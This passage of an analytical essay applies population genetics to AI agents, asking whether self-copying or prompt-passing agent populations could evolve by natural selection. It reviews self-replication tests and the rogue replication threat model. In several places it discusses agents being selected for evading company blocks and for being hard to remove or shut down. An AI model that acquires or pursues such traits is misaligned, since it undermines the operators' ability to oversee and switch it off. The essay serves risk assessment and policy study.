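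Lenski (2017) reports in *What is adaptation by natural selection?* that a typical population was about 70% fitter than its ancestor after 50,000 generations, which took about 21 years. Fitness rose fastest in roughly the first 2,000 generations, when mutations with large effects spread in visible steps. The increase then slowed, but a curve with no upper limit fits the data better than one that levels off. Averaged over the whole period, the gain was only about 0.001% per generation.

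The 70% refers to growth in direct competition with the ancestor. *The stagnation paradox* notes that readers often mistake it for faster growth in isolation, but the evolved bacteria produced fewer cells than the ancestor when each grew alone. A population of AI agents could similarly become much better at displacing its rivals without getting more work done.

The bacteria also had a large unused food supply. According to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, the medium contained about twelve times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules, but *E. coli* normally can't use citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations, and none of the other eleven has evolved it. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that citrate users reach about four times the ancestor's density.

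The bacteria had to rearrange their DNA to switch on a transporter gene, and they needed other mutations before they could grow well on citrate. Lenski doesn't attribute the long wait to a shortage of mutations, since each population had tested billions. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question whether the route depended so much on chance. They and a colleague had earlier selected directly for citrate use and obtained it within 100 generations in some cases. If they are right, the wait came partly from the experiment's daily routine, which gave the bacteria little time with citrate as their only food.

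The number of generations doesn't reliably predict when a particular ability will appear. Of twelve nearly identical populations living under the same conditions, one took 31,000 generations to evolve an ability that the others still lacked after more than twice as many. At one hour per generation, 31,000 generations take three and a half years, and at two months, more than 5,000 years. This unpredictability is another reason to doubt Boudry's estimates for a survival drive.

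The supply of useful variants matters as much as the number of generations. When Izutsu and colleagues simulated 1,500 days of the experiment, about 10,000 generations, every population adapted if 1.7 in a million new cells had a useful mutation. At a rate of one in 100 billion, most populations didn't adapt. These rates are a guide only when variation is blind, meaning that variants arise without regard to whether they are useful.

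### Why fast copying isn't fast turnover

An agent that copies itself every hour can grow from one copy to a million in 20 generations, or 20 hours. Most selective sweeps take more generations than that. In 20 generations, a variant with a 5% advantage grows from 1% of a population to only about 2.6%.

Once the agents have filled the available hardware, a new one can start only when an old one stops or someone adds machines. If capacity doubles every year, the added machines let the population double once a year, and any other new agents must replace old ones. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* therefore counts generations by the fraction of the population that is newly created. If operators replace 1% of agents a day, one generation takes about 100 days, even if copying an agent takes a minute. The 368-generation sweep would then last about a century. If operators replaced every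 agent hourly with copies of the successful ones, the sweep would last 15 days.

Lenski's bacteria can double in about an hour. Izutsu and colleagues calculate that they could recover from a millionfold dilution within a day, which would be 20 generations. They go through only 6.6 generations a day because the researchers dilute them a hundredfold each day.

Izutsu and colleagues kept 48 populations of bacteria for 150 days and diluted them 2-, 8-, 100- or 1,000-fold each day, which led to 1, 3, 6.6 or 10 generations a day. Adaptation started sooner with harsher dilution. The populations diluted 100- and 1,000-fold ended up fitter than those diluted 8-fold, with no measurable difference between the 100- and 1,000-fold groups. Harsher dilution gives selection more generations to act in but removes more new mutations while they are rare. According to theory and simulations, the best dilution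 is about eightfold when useful mutations are very rare.

Turnover also affected which traits evolved. Bacteria from the twofold group were about 24% fitter than their ancestor under twofold dilution, but only 6% fitter under hundredfold dilution. Izutsu and colleagues suggest that these bacteria may have evolved to start growing sooner or to tolerate waste left over from the previous day. Agents that operators rarely replace might likewise evolve different traits from those they restart every hour.

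*Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation* describes an alternative to sudden cuts in population: a steady outflow in which a few cells leave all the time. An operator who retires agents one by one comes closer to this, and is less likely to lose a promising new variant by accident than one who periodically restarts the fleet from a small sample.

### Following a moving target

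If the environment keeps changing, the population has to adapt at least as fast as the best trait value shifts. For a trait that varies by degree, the breeder's equation gives the change per generation. If heritability (h²) is 0.3 and the selected parents are 0.5 standard deviations above average, the population average moves by 0.15 standard deviations per generation. If the best value shifts by 0.5 standard deviations a month, the population needs more than three generations a month to keep up.

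Michael Lynch and Russell Lande, and later Reinhard Bürger and Lynch, modelled whether a population can keep up when the best value of a trait keeps changing. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews their models, in which the best value moves by k standard deviations per generation. At first the population hardly responds, because it is still close to the best value and so selection is weak. Selection gets stronger as the population falls behind, until the population's average changes as fast as the best value and stays a constant distance behind it.

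In the simplest version, a population whose average is d standard deviations from the target has its growth reduced by a factor of e^(−d²/2V), where a large V means a forgiving environment. Selection moves the average by h²d/V per generation. Setting this equal to k gives the lag:

d = kV/h²

The population can survive only if it still replaces itself at that distance. If its members would leave eʳ offspring each when the average is exactly on target, the critical rate of change is

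k_c = h²√(2r/V)

For example, let h² be 0.3 and V be 10, with two offspring per agent on target.

| Target's movement per generation | Lag behind the target | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 1.74 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 1.15 |
| 0.11 (critical rate) | 3.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 0.57 |

This population therefore can't sustain the speed of 0.15 from the breeder's equation. Selection is strong enough to produce that speed only when the population is so far from the target that its members don't replace themselves. If the target moves by 0.5 a month, the population needs about 4.5 generations a month rather than 3.3.

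Kopp and Matuszewski's rule of thumb is that natural populations can sustain evolutionary change of at most about 0.1 standard deviations per generation, though the limit can be higher with strong selection, high heritability or a large population. Populations can evolve faster for a while, but with heavy losses. During one drought, average beak size among Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations while 85% of the birds died.

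AI agents can have far more offspring than finches, but raising the maximum from two copies per agent to 100 increases the critical rate, k_c, only from 0.11 to 0.29, because k_c grows with the square root of r. An operator can also keep a poorly adapted population from dying out by paying for it, but the population still lags behind.

Generation time matters because the environment changes at its own rate, however long a generation lasts. In the example, a population with a new generation every week can follow a target that moves by up to 0.48 standard deviations a month, while one with a new generation every two months can follow a target that moves by only 0.06. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, add that individuals can adjust during their lifetimes, which biologists call plasticity. If each agent adjusts to 80% of any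 change, inherited traits have to account for only the remaining 20%, and the population can tolerate change five times as fast. Plasticity can have drawbacks that offset some of this benefit. It also weakens selection on inherited traits, much as learning did in Lo and Zhao's models.

A sudden change differs because the target then stays still, so the population can catch up if it survives long enough. In the same example, each generation closes 3% of the gap. If the target jumps by four standard deviations, the population shrinks for three generations and then recovers. If it jumps by six, the population shrinks for 16 generations, to about 1/2,600 of its original size. A population of a million would shrink to about 400, while a population of 1,000 would probably die out.

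### Changes in strength and changes in direction

New models, prices, defences and rules change the environment in which AI agents compete. These changes disrupt selection if they reverse a trait's advantage, but not if they only make it larger or smaller.

| Change | Alters only the strength of selection | Reverses its direction |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | All agents improve, but those with careful instructions still do best | Instructions that made up for the old model's weakness now get in the way |
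| Prices | Cheaper computing makes frugality less valuable | Customers start paying for thorough work instead of cheap work |
| Defences | A filter removes many agents of every kind | A filter recognises a trick that used to help agents spread |
| Rules | Fines make a practice less profitable | Fines exceed what the practice earns |

If a trait's advantage alternates between 5% and 1%, spending equal time at each, it averages 3%, and a sweep through 10,000 agents takes about 610 generations. If it alternates between +5% and −3%, the average is 1% and the sweep takes about 1,840 generations. If the gains and losses are equal, selection does not spread the trait on average.

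Cvijovic, Good and colleagues (2015) found in *Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment* that a mutation's average effect doesn't necessarily determine its fate, even if the mutation lives through many changes of environment. Environmental variability makes selection less efficient under a wide range of conditions, partly because a new variant that appears at the start of a bad period may die out before a good period arrives.

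The outcome also depends on how long each period lasts. If a 5% advantage switches from one variant to the other every 20 generations, a variant that starts at 50% rises to about 73% and then falls back. If it switches every 400 generations, the favoured variant has time to eliminate the other, which is then missing when conditions reverse. *Evaluating the maintenance of disease-associated variation at the blood group-related gene B4galnt2* describes both outcomes in a model of house mice, in which only a new mutation can restore a lost type. AI developers can avoid this loss by keeping old versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

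Slow reversals in the environment can also favour specialists. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models populations in which several useful mutations compete. A mutation that suits only the current environment can beat one with higher average fitness over the long run, because its carriers multiply quickly and so get the next useful mutation sooner. Agents tuned to this year's model and prices could likewise displace agents that would do better on average as models and prices change.

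Selection can still act on existing variation when the environment changes rapidly. In *Genomics of cellular proliferation in periodic environmental fluctuations*, researchers switched a mixed pool of mutant yeast between high and low salt and found strong selection for some existing mutations. Environmental change can also speed later adaptation. *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* used Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs. Populations that had evolved under a certain rate of environmental cycling later adapted faster at other rates too, because their mutations were more likely to produce a useful alternative.

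For AI agents, a reversal may affect a particular trick but not the broader trait behind it. A new filter can quickly make one method of evasion useless, so the agents that rely on it disappear. Agents that are good at finding new methods benefit from every such change, as long as they can pass that ability on. Being expensive to switch off could also remain an advantage through new models, new prices and most new rules. Selection would then have many generations to act on these broader traits, even if no single trick stays useful for long.

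## Which AI populations meet the conditions now

Nobody has shown that any existing AI population meets all the conditions at once. The leading laboratories have too few model families, and their generations are too long. Open-weight models are numerous, but it is uncertain how well they inherit behaviour. Agents that pass on their prompts could have short generations and high heritability, but nobody has counted them. Agents have copied themselves in tests, but the copies seem to vary too little for selection to act on.

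In the table, "measured" means somebody counted or observed the entry directly, and "inferred" means it follows from other figures or from how the systems work.

| Population | Independent lineages | Generation time | Fidelity of inheritance | Spread in reproductive success | Who decides on reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' model families | About ten (inferred) | About two months (inferred from releases) | Unknown | Unknown | The laboratory (measured) |
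| Open-weight models and derivatives | Unknown, among 1.86 million models (measured) | About two months for one base family (inferred from releases); unknown for derivatives | Heritability perhaps 0.2 (inferred, from two families) | Very uneven (measured) | Anyone who downloads a model (measured) |
| Agents that pass on prompts or memories | Unknown | Minutes are possible (inferred); actual turnover unknown | Exact if someone copies the files (inferred); unknown if agents rewrite them | Unknown | Users and companies, sometimes the agents (inferred) |
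| Agents that copy themselves | Unknown outside tests | About 50 minutes in one test (measured); days on household devices (inferred) | Close to exact (inferred) | Success from 6% to 81% between models (measured); inherited part unknown | The agent, after a human's instruction (measured) |

### Model families at the laboratories

Ten families is a rough guess. Hintze tested nine flagship models in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, including those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA, and there can't be many more at that level.

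New versions of Claude Opus come out about every two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* places Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, listed Opus 4.8 among the models on sale in June. The time between releases is a generation time only if each version descends from the one before, and companies seldom say whether a new model started from an older one's weights.

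With ten families and an effective population size (Ne) of 10, Kimura's formula gives a new trait with a 10% advantage a 21% chance of spreading to all of them, compared with 10% for a trait with no advantage. If the advantageous trait does spread, it takes about 48 generations, or eight years, to reach every family.

The models themselves change much faster than that. According to Anthropic, Claude models progressed in two years from completing software tasks that take people four minutes to completing ones that take 12 hours, a 180-fold increase. Two years is at most a dozen generations of two months each. Selection among the families that existed at the start could only have replaced them all with the best one, so developers must have designed nearly all of the improvement. Laboratories also choose among candidate models and training methods before a release, which is breeding. Outsiders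 can't easily judge how strong this selection is because laboratories rarely report how many candidates they discard.

### Open-weight models and their derivatives

Hugging Face has enough models for selection to outweigh chance if they reproduce independently, but they reproduce very unevenly. In Laufer and colleagues' counts, a model there has 0.10 fine-tuned offspring on average, with a variance of about 129. If every model had the same chance of being a parent, the variance would also be about 0.10.

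It isn't clear how much of this spread comes from traits the models pass on and how much from a well-known company releasing a model at the right moment.

New base models also cut lineages short. Willison was using GLM-5, from a Chinese open-weight family, on 11 February 2026. By 17 June he had moved to GLM-5.2, two releases later, after about four months. If developers build a new round of fine-tuned versions on the last one every week, and all move to the next base model after nine weeks, a change with a 10% advantage per round that starts in 1% of the versions will reach only about 2.3% before the move. It will then be lost unless someone trains it into the new base. Developers can reuse their training data, so a dataset may last longer as a lineage than any model trained on it.

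Nine companies offered GLM-5.2 through one marketplace in June, but their running copies all had the same weights and so count as one variant.

### Agents that pass on prompts or memories

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents such as OpenClaw, each defined by a small set of text files. An open-source framework runs the agent by sending requests to a language model. To reproduce, the agent needs to copy only those files. It doesn't need to obtain any model weights, which, according to the post, is quite difficult for current frontier models.

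This population probably comes closest to the classical conditions. Text files copy exactly, but agents can easily edit them, and the edits can pass to the next copy. In the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*, one reader expects agents to work out what would improve them and then launch a copy with those changes, which would be directed variation.

But the files can't carry every kind of difference. Another reader points out that Claude shows a fairly limited range of characters whatever prompt it is given. If most of an agent's behaviour comes from the underlying model, two lineages with different files may behave almost alike, which would make selection between them weak. An agent can also switch to another model, which might change its behaviour more than many generations of edits to its files.

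Rana and Singh cite work on an agent that refined its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Those edits alone don't count as generations, and the same is true of edits by Hendrycks's self-modifying agents.

The post's author expects the few companies with sufficiently capable models to be able to intervene against agents that depend on those models. If one company blocked a pattern of requests that most of the agents shared, the population could fall from thousands to a handful in a day, and Ne would fall with it. The survivors might be the agents best at avoiding notice, in which case the block would also select strongly for evasion. Whether the fall in Ne or the selection matters more depends on whether any agents can already evade notice when the block begins.

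Readers disagreed about how soon such agents might spread by themselves. One who was running an OpenClaw agent said it was passive and expensive and kept asking for permission. Another expected such agents to fill any available niche almost at once, because copying takes so few resources. The author replied to a third that many lineages go extinct and that much depends on how well the average mutant does compared with its parent, but nobody in the discussion had figures for that comparison.

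### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, developed by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, is an attempt to breed agents in an open market. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), each agent issues a cryptocurrency token and can have two children when the token's total valuation reaches $500,000. Phala, which provides the servers, says that children inherit traits with mutations and that agents which fail to make money shut themselves down.

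These rules provide for variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, but people are still involved. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas*, the parent's token holders vote on the characteristics of its children, although Phala advertises evolution without human intervention. Investors also determine which tokens reach the threshold. In Müller and colleagues' terms, this is closer to a breeder scenario with many breeders than to an ecosystem.

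The experiment is also small by the standards of population genetics. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* shows three generations. A founder, its two children and its four grandchildren total seven agents. Even a variant that doubled its carriers' offspring would only quadruple the ratio of carriers to other agents in two rounds of reproduction. Since a successful agent has two children, at least half of the agents must reach the threshold to keep the population from shrinking.

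Heritability is the larger uncertainty. Token prices depend on publicity and the wider cryptocurrency market, so a parent's token could reach $500,000 for reasons its children don't inherit. Spore.fun shows that developers can build a system for agents to reproduce and link it to a market, but it doesn't show that the resulting agents get better at anything.

### Agents that copy themselves

Early tests measured only whether a model could make a working copy of itself. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* describes experiments at Fudan University in which two open-weight models did so in 50% and 90% of trials. According to the post, this did not meet the standard for autonomous replication used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own.

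The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, treats getting weights out of a company's control, obtaining computing power and making money as separate abilities, according to a former member of the institute in the discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators*. *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, cites earlier evidence that more capable models get further through such tasks.

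In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported complete copying between computers in a test environment. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and the larger but older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 6–19%. The success rate was 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. A successful copy could make further copies. According to the website Live in the Future, each success took about 50 minutes. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype from the University of Toronto and other institutions that also runs its AI on the computers it has taken over.

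In October, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic studied whether AI models need a data centre to replicate. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. At the historical rate of improvement, small models would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026.

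Small models matter because they could run on household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Hintze argues that current models are so large that their secret spread would be easy to detect. This is a good argument about the largest models but a weaker one about models that fit on a television box. Zhou and Freeman think such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off, though its numbers might take days to double.

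### Do the copies inherit an advantage?

A high success rate in these tests shows that a model can copy itself, but not that its copies inherit differences that affect how many further copies they make.

Palisade's best result illustrates the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their developers' servers and can't read their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead, along with a copy of the instructions and the software around the model. The offspring of both are therefore Qwen models. Opus's offspring doesn't inherit the skill behind the 81%, and the large difference between the parents disappears after one generation.

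The open-weight models pass on their weights, so differences between them are heritable. Suppose both Qwen models were spreading in the same environment, each running copy made one attempt to copy itself per round, and nothing removed any copies. The number of copies would grow by a factor of 1.33 per round for the smaller model and 1.06 to 1.19 for the larger one, giving the smaller model a selection coefficient of about 0.12 to 0.25. The smaller model could go from 1% of the population to half in 20 to 41 rounds, or 17 to 34 hours at 50 minutes per round.

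This would be natural selection, and it could be very fast. But it would act only on two models that Qwen's developers had already made, and it would stop once the smaller model had replaced the larger one. New variation could come from notes that a copy makes about an unfamiliar device and passes to its own copies. It could also come from new model releases. Zhou and Freeman mention that a replicator might download weights from a public site instead of carrying its own, so a lineage could change its model whenever a developer released a better one.

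Tests with a few dozen attempts are too small to detect modest inherited differences. If one variant succeeds 33% of the time and another 36.3%, a relative advantage of 10%, a researcher would need about 3,300 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The researcher would then have to check that the advantage persisted in the better variant's copies, and in copies of those copies.

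### How large could such a population become?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR (2024) found nothing that would decisively prevent uncontrolled AI agents from multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. METR had expected agents to struggle to earn enough money for more hardware, but changed its view after finding many areas where even fairly weak agents might earn it.

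A reply in the discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, similarly puts the maximum at a few million instances, because running more copies of a model with roughly human ability at many tasks would take too much computing power. Both figures are judgements about resources and give little indication of how likely such a population is.

If numbers doubled every three days, one agent would have a thousand descendants after a month and a million after two. Population size would hardly limit selection. In a population of a million agents with nearly equal chances of reproducing, an advantage of one in 100,000 would give Ne × s of 10. If the copies were exact, a lack of variation would limit selection instead. Such a population could be very dangerous without evolving, so policies against it don't need to wait for evidence of natural selection.

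### Would Rana and Singh's thresholds detect selection?

Rana and Singh want developers and regulators to ask of any AI deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?" Their assessment has five parts:

- whether the system can replicate or create new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other material persist from one instance to the next
- whether rewriting, fine-tuning, merging or self-modification produces variation
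- whether rewards, benchmarks, market performance or evasion create selection pressure
- whether the system has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or other parts of its environment

These parts cover Lewontin's three conditions and add two questions about autonomy. But each can have a yes-or-no answer, and the proposal gives no figures for the quantities that determine how strong selection is.

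| Quantity | In the assessment | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective population size (Ne) | Absent | The number of offspring each agent leaves |
| Generation time | Absent | The dates on which parents and offspring started |
| Heritability | Only whether material persists | The same behavioural test for parents and their offspring |
| Selection coefficient (s) | Only whether selection pressure exists | Offspring counts for agents with and without a trait |

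One company might run ten agents and replace them once a year, while another runs a million and replaces them every hour. If both let agents pass on notes and launch copies, both would meet every yes-or-no condition for natural selection. But for a trait with a 1% advantage, and with nearly equal chances of reproduction among agents, Ne × s is 0.1 in the first company and 10,000 in the second. The second company also goes through 8,760 generations a year, compared with one in the first.

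Rana and Singh's proposal would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tool libraries, adapters, merges and deployment settings. If the records included dates and each agent's parent, a regulator could use them to calculate generation times and estimate Ne. The regulator would still need behavioural tests to measure heritability.

The proposed thresholds are mostly rules for releasing a system. It must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Its variants must carry revocable signatures, and it must run in a sandbox with independent logs of risky actions and pass shutdown tests set in advance. These rules suit self-copying agents, for which the safest number of unsupervised copies is zero and nobody needs to know the effective population size (Ne). They would do less to limit selection among agents that companies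 copy on purpose. A company could follow every rule and, by keeping the agents its customers complained about losing, still breed agents that are hard to remove.

### One population, all the conditions

Suppose companies run 10,000 customer-service agents, each with its own file of instructions and notes, and start new agents from the files of existing ones. One hundred agents carry a note that makes them awkward to remove. The number of offspring per agent has a variance of 5, so Ne is about 2,000. The companies replace 5% of the agents a day, so a generation lasts 20 days. Agents tidy up their notes before passing them on, so 2% of carriers' offspring lose the trait. A carrier's offspring are 98 percentage points more likely to have the trait than a non-carrier's, which gives a heritability of 0.98. New models and rules will remove the advantage after a year, or 18 generations.

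The table shows results for different values of s. The chance of surviving drift comes from Kimura's formula, with copying losses subtracted from the advantage. The last two columns assume the trait survives and ignore further random changes.

| Advantage (s) | Chance of surviving drift | Time to reach half the population | Share after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Over 99% | 5 months | 96% |
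| 50% | Over 99% | 8 months | 86% |
| 10% | 96% | 3.6 years | 3.7% |
| 5% | 69% | 11 years | 1.7% |
| 3% | 31% | Never | 1.2% |
| 1% | Close to zero | Never | 0.8% |

As the trait's advantage shrinks, generation time is the first condition to fail, because the trait needs an advantage of at least 32% to reach half the population within the year. Copying accuracy is the next to fail. With an advantage below about 4%, the trait would never reach half the population, however long conditions stayed the same, and below about 2% it would disappear. The head count and effective population size (Ne) look large enough for any advantage (s) above 0.05%, since Ne × s is then above 1. Chance still matters when the advantage is small, because only 100 agents carry the trait at the start.

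If the companies replaced every agent daily, a year would contain 365 generations, and the advantage needed to reach half would drop from 32% to about 4%. Copying losses would then become the main obstacle. If the companies also copied the files exactly, an advantage of 1.3% would be enough.

The result also depends on the agents having separate files. Suppose five companies each gave all their agents one shared file and kept or replaced those agents as a group. There would still be 10,000 agents, but Ne would be about 5. Even with exact copying and unlimited time, a trait that started in one company with a 32% advantage would have only about a 49% chance of spreading to all five, compared with 20% for a trait with no advantage.
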